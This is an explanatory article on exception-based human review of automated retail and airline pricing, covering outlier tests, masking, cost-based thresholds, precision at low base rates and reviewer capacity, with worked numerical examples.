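# Exception-Based Human Review of Automated Pricing

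## What it means to review prices by exception

Exception-based review is a way of supervising software that sets prices. The software changes prices without prior approval, a test compares the new prices with some standard, and staff look only at those that fail. Airlines, hotels and online retailers work this way because their software changes far more prices than people could check.

Two kinds of software do most automated pricing. A repricer changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to costs, stock or competitors' prices. A revenue management system forecasts demand for a fixed capacity, such as the seats on a flight or the rooms in a hotel, and uses the forecast to set prices or decide which fares to sell. An exception is a price, forecast or sales pattern that a test has singled out for human attention. A flag is the signal that sends the exception to a reviewer.

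### The path of an automated price

The path is easiest to follow in online retail. Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide*, written for developers who build repricers for independent sellers on its site, describes each step. Amazon notifies the seller's software of changes to any of the top 20 offers for a product, the price at another retailer, or the Featured Offer, which a customer gets by clicking "Add to Cart". The software looks up the product and calculates a new price using a rule the seller chose earlier, such as matching the lowest price. It can check the price in an optional preview that reports problems, and then it submits the price for Amazon to accept or reject. The seller agreed in advance by enrolling the product in the rule. Amazon also offers its own repricer, which usually updates prices in less than 15 minutes, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*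 page.

Before publishing a price, the software checks it against a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest prices it may publish for the item. Walmart's *Repricing during item setup*, a guide for independent sellers on Walmart's site, gives an example with a floor of $23.99 and a ceiling of $49.99. If a competitor drops its price to $19.99, a repricer with a matching rule lowers the seller's price only to $23.99.

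A big retailer that prices its own stock has more inputs to worry about. *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System*, a 2019 paper by Ramakrishnan, Li and their co-authors at Walmart, describes the company's system. The pricing algorithm used competitors' prices, distributors' costs, the prices of other sellers on the site and the prices in Walmart's own stores. Many of these sources were prone to errors, and Walmart did not control all of them. If someone mistypes a supplier's cost, the algorithm calculates correctly from the wrong figure, and the wrong price goes on the site. Sales made at that price can be hard to undo. For example, selling download codes for a computer game at a wrong price can lose the company a lot of money within minutes, with no way of recovering it.

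Automated pricing of a flight or hotel night starts from bookings and a demand forecast. At many airlines, staff set a list of fares in advance and the system decides which to offer on each departure, so a reviewer may correct the forecast without ever changing a price.

### Four routes to the customer

Most automated prices go live without anyone looking at them. The software calculates each price, and customers see it once it passes whatever limits and tests exist.

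Tests flag some prices only after they go live. Walmart had a daily job that ran its models over the whole catalogue at current prices and sent the most serious cases to a review team. Customers could keep buying at a flagged price until someone dealt with it.

An automatic hold keeps a suspicious price off the site until someone releases or corrects it. Walmart also had a hold for prices with a high potential loss. It blocked the new price and alerted a category specialist (an employee who knows that type of product).

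A person sets the remaining prices. At Walmart, the specialist who opened the alert could either correct the underlying problem or type in a price by hand. Typing in a price is an override, which means that a person replaces the system's price, forecast or control with another value.

Amazon makes much the same distinction between flags and holds in the codes it returns to sellers' software. According to Amazon's *Manage Listings Issues*, a "warning" lets the price through. For example, a seller gets a warning when an uncompetitive price keeps an offer from becoming the Featured Offer. An "error" blocks the update. If it is a "potential high pricing error", the seller has to confirm or change the price.

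The choice between flagging a new price and holding it matters most when nobody reviews the case. A flagged price stays live, so the product keeps selling at that price even if it is wrong. A hold keeps the old price in place, which can also cause a loss if the change was correct, for example because the supplier's cost had just doubled.

### The arithmetic of checking everything

If a retailer makes one million price changes a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing them all takes about 8,300 hours a day. That would require 1,042 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. Covering weekends with reviewers who work five days a week raises the number to about 1,460. Cutting each review to five seconds would still require about 174 people a day, and five seconds is not long enough to find out whether a supplier's cost is right.

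One million is a realistic figure for a large retailer. Walmart's system handled more than that in 2019, and the price-tracking firm Profitero estimated in 2013 that Amazon made over 2.5 million changes a day, as Quartz reported in *Amazon changes its prices more than 2.5 million times a day*.

I would not say that headcount alone makes it impossible for an airline to review every fare it files. ATPCO, the company that collects fares from airlines and distributes them to sellers, processes an average of 18 million fare changes a day across the industry, according to its chief executive, Burgess (2026), in *Charting the course ahead*. An even split among its more than 450 member airlines would give each about 40,000 changes a day, which some 42 people could read at 30 seconds per change. The split is certainly not even, and large carriers will have many more.

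The harder obstacle there is what happens after filing, because revenue management systems keep opening and closing those fares across thousands of departures.

Reviewing every price also causes delays, so a repricer that can respond to a competitor's price change within 15 minutes loses that advantage if each new price has to wait for a reviewer.

In exception review, a firm starts from its review capacity, the number of flagged cases that staff can examine in a given time, and selects cases to fit. Ten people spending 30 seconds on each case can review 9,600 cases in an eight-hour day. For a retailer with a million price changes, that is just under 1%, so the test that flags cases has to let at least 99% of the changes through without review, whether or not the prices are right.

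### Taylor's exception principle

The idea is much older than pricing software. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer known for timing factory work with a stopwatch, presented it to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1903. Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, the later book edition, describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who thinks he should initial every one and feels that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor found this a sad sight and offered the "exception principle" as its direct opposite. He wrote that it was already coming into use, though mostly in isolated cases and without people recognising it as a general principle.

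Taylor said the manager should receive only condensed reports that cover every element of the business and always allow comparison. An assistant first goes through them carefully and points out the exceptions "to the past averages or to the standards", both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see in a few minutes how things are going, without reading the underlying detail, and spend the rest of his time on policy and on judging the character and fitness of the important people under him.

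Automated pricing keeps the division of labour but changes two things that Taylor thought important. Taylor's human assistant read all the summaries, whereas in automated pricing software sorts the prices and perhaps nobody reads the ones it doesn't flag. Taylor's manager also got a summary of the whole business along with the exceptions. A reviewer who works through a queue of flagged prices may get no such summary, and would have trouble noticing that a whole department had drifted 5% too low if no single item looked odd.

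Taylor's insistence on good exceptions as well as bad ones also applies to pricing, since a price can be too low or too high. *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* (2026) deals only with prices that are too high. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to choose comparable products, weigh how they differ in value and write a reason for the verdict, so that a human auditor can check the reason and overrule the verdict. This is fairly close to the job of Taylor's assistant, but a retailer that relied on it alone would miss prices that were too low.

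### Approvals, fixed limits and audits

Firms have other ways of controlling automated prices, and it is easy to confuse them with exception review.

One way to review automated prices is to have a person approve every one. Research on aircraft automation distinguishes management-by-consent, in which the automation cannot act until a person explicitly agrees, from management-by-exception, in which it can act on its own. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, the workload was high and the task was not critical. Those conditions describe pricing fairly well if each price is considered on its own, though a million uncritical prices can add up to something critical. An automatic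 hold requires consent for a small number of prices and lets the rest go ahead without it.

The same arrangement appears in research on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels. At the fourth, the user is an "approver", whom the agent involves only after a failure, in a high-risk situation or under conditions the user set beforehand. The paper lists as an open question how to stop such users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals, which could also happen with price reviewers.

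Floors and ceilings need no reviewer once someone has set them. Amazon's *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API* calls them "guardrails" and tells developers to put them in place when they assign a pricing rule, which then runs 24 hours a day. They take little effort to run and work instantly, but they only block prices outside the limits. With Walmart's example limits, an item that ought to cost $45 can sell at $24 all week without reaching the floor. An exception test can catch this because it can compare the $24 with the item's cost, its past prices or competitors' prices. The two methods overlap a little, because Amazon rejects a price that a seller submits outside the seller's own limits, and someone then has to change the price or the limit.

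An audit examines prices that customers have already seen. It comes too late to prevent a loss, but an auditor can draw a random sample from all prices, including those that no test flagged. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot learn much about the others.

### Treating an unflagged price as approved

Exception review assumes that a firm may treat an unflagged price as approved, although nobody has approved it in the ordinary sense. The firm infers from the lack of a flag that a reviewer would have found nothing wrong. The following sections test this assumption.

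The assumption can also be built into the tests themselves. To teach their models what a normal price looked like, Ramakrishnan and Li took items from Walmart's catalogue, removed those with extreme values and assumed that most of the rest had correct prices. They knew some errors remained but expected very few. This was a sensible start, since no one could have checked over four million items by hand, but a common error that looked ordinary would have gone into the data as an example of a good price.

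How far the assumption holds depends on the counts of four kinds of case. The numbers below are invented, except for the 0.1% share of wrong prices, which Ramakrishnan and Li thought reasonable for their own test data.

| | Price is wrong | Price is right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 998,800 | 999,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

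The 200 flagged prices with nothing wrong are false alarms, and the 400 wrong prices that the tests didn't flag are misses. Precision is the share of flagged prices that are wrong, here 600 out of 800, or 75%. Recall is the share of wrong prices that the tests flag, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

In this example 99.96% of the unflagged prices are right, but this is a weak reason to treat them as approved, because 99.9% of all the prices were right before anyone ran a test. When errors are this rare, almost any group of prices will be nearly all correct, so the figure is little help in judging the test. The share of errors caught, 60%, is more informative. So is the money lost on the 400 missed errors, which could be trivial or could exceed everything the reviewers saved.

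All these counts also depend on what a firm means by a wrong price. At Walmart, the category specialists were satisfied if an item's price and cost were correct. The developers also wanted to catch incorrect competitor prices in the data, because these could distort the item's price later. A flag raised by an incorrect competitor price could therefore be a false alarm to the specialists but a real error to the developers.

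Once a firm has chosen a definition, it can calculate precision from its reviewers' verdicts, if those verdicts are right. Recall is much harder to calculate. Ramakrishnan and Li wrote that they could not measure it for the live system because they did not know which errors existed. The 400 in the table is a number assumed for the example. A real firm would not know which of its 999,200 unflagged prices were wrong.

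## The tests that mark a price as an exception

A test compares each price with something else, such as last week's price or the supplier's cost, and flags the price if the two are too far apart. Firms have to test prices this way because they have no list of correct prices to check against. If they had one, they would charge those prices. Firms use six kinds of comparison, and each relies on an assumption that can be false.

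### Six comparisons

The simplest test marks any price below the floor or above the ceiling. It works if whoever set the limits knew the range of sensible prices and that range has not changed since. Limits for a whole category have to be so wide that they catch very little. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tried limits of £0.50 and £5,000 on rail fares while looking for ways to remove bad data from its inflation figures. Removing the fares outside those limits changed the fares index by less than 0.01 in every month.

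One test compares the new price with the previous one and flags a change that exceeds a limit. The ONS chose this method for rail fares and second-hand cars, and flags a product if its average price more than triples, or falls to less than a third, from one month to the next. In November 2021, for example, a car worth about £100,000 also had a single quote of around £10 million, which raised its average price more than 16-fold. The test depends on the previous price being right. If a wrong price stays up for a week, later prices are compared with it, and the test may then flag the correction. The test can also miss a large change made in small steps. A price that falls 10% a day for ten days loses 65% of its value without breaking a one-third limit.

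Comparing a price with many of the item's own past prices is safer than using only the last one, but it assumes that the item has one usual price. Rail fares often have two, because a child's ticket costs £1 when someone buys it with an adult's, and the ONS found that limits set around one of these prices tended to exclude the other. A shop that alternates between a full price and a regular promotion would have the same problem. The method also assumes that market prices stay roughly the same. When the ONS tested used cars against a single range for the whole period from 2020 to 2022, the rapid price rises of 2021 probably caused the test to flag more and more genuine high prices.

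When a product's price history is short or unreliable, a system can compare its price with those of similar products. Deciding which products are comparable is difficult because two with nearly identical descriptions may differ in pack size, brand or features. *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* addresses this by rating each comparable product as better or worse than the one under test. A better product at a lower price suggests that the tested price is too high, and a worse product at a higher price suggests that it is not. Under a strict version of the rule, the system clears a $150 wireless mouse if even one inferior mouse sells for $180. Under a voting version, it flags the $150 mouse if three better mice sell for $100 and two worse ones sell for $200, because most of the comparisons suggest that the price is too high. On 40 products labelled by human auditors,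 everything the strict rule flagged was overpriced, but it caught only 38% of the overpriced products. Voting caught 63%, but fewer than half of its flags were correct.

Another test looks for disagreement among the inputs, such as between the price and the cost, or between the cost and competitors' prices. This can also show which figure is wrong. Walmart's system for independent sellers on its site builds a ceiling from several reference prices, including competitors' prices and the price in Walmart's own stores. Sarpal, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Marketplace Price Anomaly Detection System at Scale* that any of these may be wrong. For instance, a T-shirt is harder to match with the same product on a competitor's site than a book is, because books have ISBNs. A bad match can produce a ceiling so low that the system removes a reasonably priced offer, or so high that an absurdly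 priced one stays up. The test also needs inputs that are independent of each other. If the software calculated the price from a wrong cost, the two will agree and the test will miss the error.

The last kind of test checks whether sales are ahead of or behind the forecast, without looking at the price. Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, study versions for trains and flights that compare bookings so far with the normal range for that point in the booking period. A sales test can catch a wrong price that the other tests miss. But it works only after customers have seen the price, and it needs a good forecast. It also can't distinguish a pricing error from a change in demand caused by a heatwave or a football final.

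### Scoring the distance

A test that uses many past or comparable prices needs a rule for how far is too far. The best-known rule is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average:

z = (x − x̄) / s

Here x is the price under test, x̄ is the average of the prices and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average. A common rule flags any price with a z-score above 3 or below −3.

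The robust z-score replaces the average and the standard deviation with medians, and for prices it is best to take logarithms first:

z = (ln p − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

In this formula, p is the price under test and m is the median of the logarithms of the prices in the comparison. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those logarithms from m. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable with a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest flagging scores above 3.5 or below -3.5.

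Logarithms help because pricing errors tend to multiply a price rather than add to it. On a log scale, halving a price and doubling it are changes of the same size. On an ordinary scale, doubling is the larger change, so limits at equal distances above and below the average catch rises more easily than falls. The ONS gives the example of a test that allows the ratio of new price to old to move 0.99 either side of 1. A price would reach the upper limit if it nearly doubled, but would have to fall by 99% to reach the lower one.

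Tukey's outer fences, named after the American statistician John Tukey, use quartiles. A quarter of the prices lie below the first quartile, Q1, and a quarter lie above the third, Q3:

lower fence = Q1 − 3 × (Q3 − Q1)

upper fence = Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − Q1)

The outer fences rarely produce false alarms when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that about 1% of random samples of 20 values contain any value outside them, compared with 23% for the inner fences, which use a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 3.

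When the ONS tested outer fences on monthly changes in rail fares, the fences flagged 23.85% of the data, whereas the fixed limits of a third and three flagged 0.02%. Most fares change only once a year, so in a typical month the middle half of the changes are all close to zero. The quartiles almost coincide, and the fences lie close to them. The robust z-score has the same problem. If more than half of an item's past prices are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. One remedy is to set a minimum spread. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) sets a minimum of 0.15 for the denominator, so that ordinary variation of about 15% does not raise a flag, and flags scores of 4 or more in either direction.

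### How an extreme price hides itself

The ordinary z-score has a worse defect, which statisticians call masking. An extreme price pulls the average towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, which makes its own score smaller.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, show how a wrong value can inflate the standard deviation and so keep its own z-score low. They use five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 25.41, and the wrong value's z-score is only 1.79. Its robust score, calculated without logarithms, is 1,277.5.

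No error in that example, however large, could have scored above 1.79. The highest possible z-score among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.79 for five values and 2.85 for ten. A rule that flags scores above 3 therefore can never flag anything among ten or fewer prices. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) shows that several extreme values lower the maximum further. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a set of ten numbers in which eight lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the two obvious outliers, 8.2 and 8.3, score only 1.87 and 1.91.

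Leaving the new price out of the calculation solves only part of the problem, because the history may still contain an old error. Suppose an item's last nine prices were all close to $40 except for one mistaken price of $4. If the same mistake happens again, the second $4 gets a z-score of −2.65 against those nine prices, and the rule does not flag it.

A median is reliable only while fewer than about half the values are wrong. Sarpal and colleagues found items for which most of the historical reference prices were far too high, so a median would treat those prices as normal.

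### A $40 product in four situations

Suppose a retailer sells a water filter cartridge for $40. The numbers in this example are invented, and the six tests use the following information:

| Test | Information | Rule for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Floor and ceiling | $15 and $100 | Price outside the limits |
| Size of one change | Last price $40 | Less than a third or more than three times the last price |
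| Own past prices | $38, $39, $39, $40, $40, $40, $41, $41, $42 | Robust z-score of 4 or more in either direction, with a minimum spread of 0.15 |
| Comparable items | $28, $32, $35, $38, $40, $43, $46, $50, $56 | Outside Tukey's outer fences on log prices |
| Inputs | Cost $28; competitors' prices $39, $40, $42 | Below cost, or more than 1.5 times the competitors' median |
| Sales | Forecast of 10 a day | Fewer than 3 or more than 20 in a day |

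In case (a), someone misplaces a decimal point and the cartridge goes on sale at $4. In case (b), the retailer is clearing out the cartridge at $20, and nobody has updated the forecasting system. In case (c), the supplier sends the cost of a pack of two, $56, instead of the cost of one. The software applies its usual markup and lists a single cartridge at $80. In case (d), the cartridge is new, its price of $40 is correct, and no competitor sells it.

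| Test | (a) Decimal slip, $4 | (b) Clearance, $20 | (c) Pack price, $80 | (d) New product, $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and ceiling | Flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Size of one change | Flag (0.1 times) | No flag (0.5 times) | No flag (2 times) | Cannot run |
| Own past prices | Flag (z = −15.4) | Flag (z = −4.6) | Flag (z = 4.6) | Cannot run |
| Comparable items | Flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |
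| Inputs | Flag (below cost) | Flag (below cost) | Flag (twice competitors' median) | No flag (cost only) |
| Sales | Flag (150 sold) | Flag (35 sold) | Flag (1 sold) | Cannot run |

All six tests catch the decimal slip, though the sales test does so only after 150 customers have bought a cartridge at $24 below cost. The comparison with other cartridges catches it because the outer fences are calculated on log prices, which puts them at about $15 and $104. In plain dollars the fences would be $2 and $79, and the $4 price would have passed.

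The clearance and the pack error are harder to tell apart, because the same three tests flag both, even though only the clearance price is right. The direction is different here, but it doesn't reliably separate the two, since a pack error can also make a price too low. If the $40 listing had been for a pack of two and the software had used the cost of one, the price would have been $20, the same as in the clearance. A record that the retailer planned a sale distinguishes the two cases, and Walmart's models take into account whether an item is in a promotion.

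Sales volumes can also help identify clearances. In later work on data from supermarket tills, the ONS looked for products whose price had at least halved while the number sold had fallen by 90% or more. A price cut normally increases sales, so this combination suggests that the shop is selling the last of its stock. About 60% of the cases that the price and quantity rules flagged fell in January or May, a pattern that random typing errors would not produce. Spot checks found advent calendars and Christmas chocolates among them.

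Comparing price with cost does not catch the pack error, because the markup on $56 is the same as it was on $28. Only a comparison with competitors' prices reveals the mistake. A ceiling of $75 would also have caught it, but could block a genuine price rise.

The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the price is right for the new product than for an old one, because three of the six tests could not run. Suppose the supplier had made the same mistake with the new cartridge and the software had listed it at $80. None of the tests would have flagged that price, because it is inside the limits and the fences, it has the usual markup, and there is no competitor to compare it with. A retailer could forecast sales from similar products, but the forecast would be rough, and a slow first week is not unusual for a new product.

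### Unusual, mistaken and harmful prices

The example shows that a flag can mean a price is unusual, mistaken or harmful. A price is unusual if it is far from whatever the test compares it with. It is mistaken if it differs from the price the firm's own rules would have produced with correct data. It is harmful if it causes significant damage to the firm or its customers.

The clearance price is unusual but not a mistake, and it need not be harmful if the retailer would otherwise have thrown the cartridges away. Nearly all the prices that a test flags can be like this. *The Role of the Tukey Algorithm in Validation Procedures for Prices Data* (2008) describes how the ONS used to check the prices that its collectors recorded in shops. Out of more than 100,000 prices, simple limits flagged about 2,000, and a method based on the Tukey algorithm flagged about 4,000 more. Staff checked all of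 the first group and half of the second, and accepted about 100 prices for every one they rejected. The collectors' handheld computers had already queried odd entries in the shop, which must have removed many of the real errors. Even so, the ONS abandoned its practice of presuming each flagged price wrong until someone showed it was right.

A price can also be wrong without being unusual. If someone types the cartridge's cost as $28.50 instead of $28, the software will charge about $40.71, and no test will flag it. The harm here is negligible, but ordinary-looking mistakes can also be a sign of a larger problem. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe 20 measurements, four of which were wrong because the instrument was badly set. Only one of the four, 17.64, stood out among values between 7 and 8. Anyone who corrected only that one would have missed the other three and the cause.

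Harm can occur without either of the others. Suppose a competitor cuts its price by $1 a week and the retailer's software matches it until the cartridge sells for $29. The data are correct, the software has followed its rule, and the price is close to recent prices and equal to the competitor's. But the cartridge costs the retailer $28, plus $3 for shipping that the rule doesn't count, so the retailer loses $2 on every sale. None of the six tests would flag this, since the price is still above the $28 cost.

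Two mistakes can also do very different amounts of harm. The $4 price loses $3,600 on the first day. The $80 price loses the retailer about $68 a day in profit, because it makes $52 on one cartridge instead of $12 on each of ten. The customer who paid $80 also has a reason to complain. Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Walmart rank flagged items by a similar estimate, the possible loss per unit multiplied by the number in stock. An item priced at $4 with none in stock would therefore come last, however extreme its z-score.

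Reviewers may not agree on which of the three they are looking for. In *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection*, professional auditors labelled whether each product's price was anomalously high. Their agreement was good but far from complete, at 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the gap to the question itself, because what counts as too high depends on the market and on who is judging.

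## How thresholds are set

Lowering a test's threshold catches more wrong prices but also sends reviewers more correct ones, so a firm has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each extra error it catches. It can compare the cost of a review with the money the review is likely to save. It can also rank the cases and review as many as its staff have time for.

### The cost rule

Suppose a test has singled out a price. Let p be the probability that the price is wrong, and L the loss that a correction could still prevent. If nobody reviews the price, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs c, and the reviewer corrects a wrong price with probability r. The expected cost with a review is therefore c + p × (1 − r) × L. The review is worthwhile if this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

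p × L × r > c

L leaves out money the firm has already lost, because a reviewer who opens the case at noon cannot undo the morning's sales.

The retailer lost $3,600 in a day when the $40 cartridge went on sale at $4. Suppose a review costs $3, for five minutes of an employee's time at $36 an hour, and reviewers correct 80% of the wrong prices they see. If a review could save the whole $3,600, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of an error exceeded about 0.1%. When the same cartridge was listed at $80, the retailer lost $68 a day. A review that could save one day of that loss would be worthwhile only if the probability of an error exceeded 5.5%.

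The rule doesn't account for reviewers changing prices that were correct. If they do this to 2% of the correct prices they see, and each mistake costs $100, then reviewing a case with an 8% probability of error carries an extra expected cost of $1.84, which raises the total expected cost of the review from $3 to $4.84.

### Control limits and cost variances

This reasoning comes from factories. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, asked how much the quality of mass-produced goods could vary before it was worth looking for a cause. He proposed control limits, and staff investigate when a measurement falls outside them. If a healthy process stays inside the limits with probability P, staff will search for nonexistent trouble about (1 − P) × N times in N samples. Wider limits reduce these wasted searches but miss more real trouble, and Shewhart wanted limits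 that balanced the two costs.

Shewhart usually set the limits three standard deviations either side of the expected value. He did not calculate the balance, but chose these limits because experience suggested that this was "an acceptable economic value". If a retailer applied them to one million correct prices whose scores followed a bell curve, it would get about 2,700 false alarms. Limits of two standard deviations would produce about 45,500. Without the bell curve, Shewhart could guarantee only that fewer than one case in nine would fall outside three standard deviations, which allows up to 111,000 false alarms.

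Accountants face a similar problem with cost variances, the differences between what something cost and what it should have cost. *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* criticized quality-control procedures for not explicitly including the cost of an investigation or the benefit of finding and correcting the cause. Harold Bierman, Lawrence Fouraker and Robert Jaedicke had already put both into a rule in 1961, which Koehler (1967) explains in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*. In their rule, P is the probability that chance alone caused an overspend, C is the cost of investigating and L is the future loss if nobody acts. A manager should investigate if (1 − P) × L is greater than C. This is the cost rule with r equal to 1, since it assumes that investigating a real problem always solves it.

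Koehler reproduces an example of Bierman's in which a department with a yearly budget of $10,000 spends $13,000. An investigation costs $40. If the overspend has a real cause, it will continue for four years, and Bierman values the future loss at about $9,000. The manager should therefore investigate unless the probability that the overspend was due to chance is above 99.6%.

Later models added more information, and Kaplan (1975) surveyed them in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances*. According to *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances* (Gribbin, 1989), Kaplan classified the models by whether they used one observation or several, and by whether they included the costs and benefits of investigating. Kaplan's own model also let a manager wait for another observation, at the risk of running a faulty process for longer. A retailer makes the same choice when it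 waits for another hour of sales before deciding whether a price is wrong. Waiting an hour costs little if a cartridge is selling slowly, but could be expensive if the cartridge is priced at $4.

### Can a firm know the numbers?

The probability of an error is the hardest of the four numbers to get right, and Bierman and his co-authors got it wrong. In the $13,000 example, they calculate P as 62%, which is the probability that an overspend caused by chance would be at least $3,000. The rule requires the probability that chance caused this particular overspend. Koehler credits Leo McMenimen with a counterexample, a company where only chance affects costs. The calculation might give 30% for one of its overspends, but the correct answer is 100% because chance causes all of them.

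The same mistake is easy to make with prices, by assuming that a price with a z-score of 3 is probably wrong because that score is rare among correct prices. The probability also depends on how common errors are. Gribbin reports that another accounting researcher, Dyckman, criticised the 1961 rule in 1969 for ignoring what managers already knew about this. A retailer can estimate the probability of an error at a given score by reviewing a sample of prices with that score and counting the errors. It needs to include prices below the threshold to find out what a lower threshold would catch.

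The avoidable loss, L, depends on how long the error would last without a review, which the firm usually has to guess. Koehler calculated that Bierman's overspend had only about a 3% chance of going undetected in the yearly checks and continuing into a fourth year. The guess hardly matters in that example, because even if L is $3,000 instead of $9,000, the manager should still investigate unless chance is at least 98.7% likely to be the cause. With a $3 review and a possible loss of $20, however, misjudging L by a factor of three could easily change the decision.

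Models of cost variances mostly did not address whether a review works. *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models* notes that earlier studies assumed a full investigation would give perfect information. Hoang and Quick (1993), in *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*, point out that Kaplan's model assumes a manager can always correct a faulty process, and leaves out investigations that fail to find the fault. They give rising prices as an example of a change that may be impossible to reverse. A price reviewer can likewise confirm that a supplier has doubled its price but can't reverse the increase.

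Even the $3 cost of a review is uncertain. Koehler expected false alarms to take longer than real problems, because a reviewer can stop as soon as the error turns up but has to rule out every likely cause before clearing a correct price. He also noted that salaried investigators cost the same whether or not they take on one more case. The cost of a review is therefore the other work they could have done in that time, which for a busy team means the money it could have saved on another case.

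### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose again that 1,000 of a retailer's one million price changes, or 0.1%, are wrong. Its test catches 90% of the wrong prices and flags 1% of the right ones. The test catches 900 errors but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 right prices, so reviewers get 10,890 flags. Precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%.

The general formula is:

precision = b × R / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

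Here b is the base rate, meaning the share of all prices that are wrong, R is recall, and F is the share of correct prices that the test flags. With the same test, precision would be about 48% at a base rate of 1% and under 1% at a base rate of 0.01%. A retailer that fixes a faulty data feed can therefore make its test less precise, because there are fewer errors left to catch. When Ramakrishnan and Li lowered the share of errors in Walmart's test data from 25% to 0.1%, all five of their models did worse. A precision figure from a sample full of known errors is therefore likely to be too high for a live catalogue.

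Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more errors. The table below shows the size of both effects, assuming the scores of right and wrong prices follow bell curves of equal width. The curves are spaced so that the third row matches the example above. The last column shows the cost of finding each additional error compared with the row above, at $3 a review.

| Right prices flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Total flags | Precision | Review cost per extra error |
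|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 456 | 100 | 556 | 82% | $4 |
| 0.1% | 698 | 999 | 1,697 | 41% | $14 |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8% | $137 |
| 5% | 975 | 49,950 | 50,925 | 2% | about $1,600 |

The extra flags are much less likely than the average flag to be real errors. Moving from the second row to the third adds 9,193 flags, of which only 202, or about 2%, are real errors. Moving to the fourth row adds another 40,035 flags and just 75 errors. The cost rule has to use these figures because the firm is deciding whether the additional cases are worth reviewing. If reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, each extra correction costs about $171 in the third row and about $2,000 in the fourth. A firm that could save an average of $1,000 per correction should therefore review the flags added in the third row but not those added in the fourth.

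Developers often choose a threshold without using any costs. A common method is to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives them equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first of the four rows has the highest F1 score, about 0.59, but choosing it would leave 544 errors uncaught, even if each were worth $1,000. Ramakrishnan and Li used F1 to compare their models, but for the live system they gave precision more weight, including a minimum of 80% for one model, because they wanted people to trust the system, especially at first. The simple cost rule leaves out trust, which matters because reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully.

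### Cutting the list to fit the staff

The 10,890 flags would take a team of ten more than a day to review, even at 30 seconds each. At five minutes each, the team could review only 960 a day. A firm in this position can use a capacity rule, which ranks the flags by the loss a review is likely to prevent and cuts the list where staff time runs out.

The firm should rank prices for review by expected loss, which is the probability that a price is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. Suppose one price is 90% likely to be wrong but could cost the firm only $20, while another is 8% likely to be wrong but could cost it $3,600. The expected losses are $18 and $288, so the firm should review the second price first. If reviews take different amounts of time, the firm should rank prices by expected saving per minute of review. If the second price took an hour to check and the first took one minute,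 the second would drop below the first, because checking it would save $4.80 a minute against $18.

Walmart's live system put items flagged by both of its models first, then items flagged only by the more accurate one, then the rest. Within each group, it ranked items mainly by possible loss. This avoided estimating an exact probability, but an item flagged by both models could come ahead of one with a far larger expected loss.

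Rail companies are also short of analysts' time. Deutsche Bahn's experts can reasonably adjust less than 1% of forecasts, so Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier detection in network revenue management*, rank departures with unusual bookings. Their method groups stretches of line whose bookings rise and fall together, then makes a separate list for each group. They recommend considering staffing when deciding how similar the bookings in a group must be, because that threshold determines how many lists the analysts get.

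Under a capacity rule, the threshold is the score or expected loss of the last case the staff have time to review. In the bell-curve example, with five-minute reviews and cases ranked by score alone, five reviewers would see about 415 of the 1,000 errors, ten would see about 590 and twenty about 715. If half of a team of ten is on holiday, about 175 more errors go unreviewed that day, even though nobody has decided that these errors are acceptable and the prices are no safer than the day before.

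A fixed capacity also works badly when errors rise suddenly. If a supplier's faulty file creates 50,000 wrong prices overnight, the team still reviews 960 cases. One fix to the file may correct all the prices, but someone has to notice that the errors have a common cause. On a quiet day, the team may review cases that hardly need it.

A firm can use the cost rule to judge whether its review team is the right size. If the last case reviewed each day typically yields $40 in expected savings and costs $3 to review, the firm should hire more reviewers. If it yields $1, the firm should shorten the list, even though the staff have time for more. A firm can also save staff time by looking briefly at every case first. Spending five minutes on each of the 10,890 flags would take about 908 hours. Spending 30 seconds on each, then five minutes on the 2,000 most doubtful, would take about 257 hours,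 though reviewers would wrongly clear some errors in the quick look.

### Prices that are too low and too high

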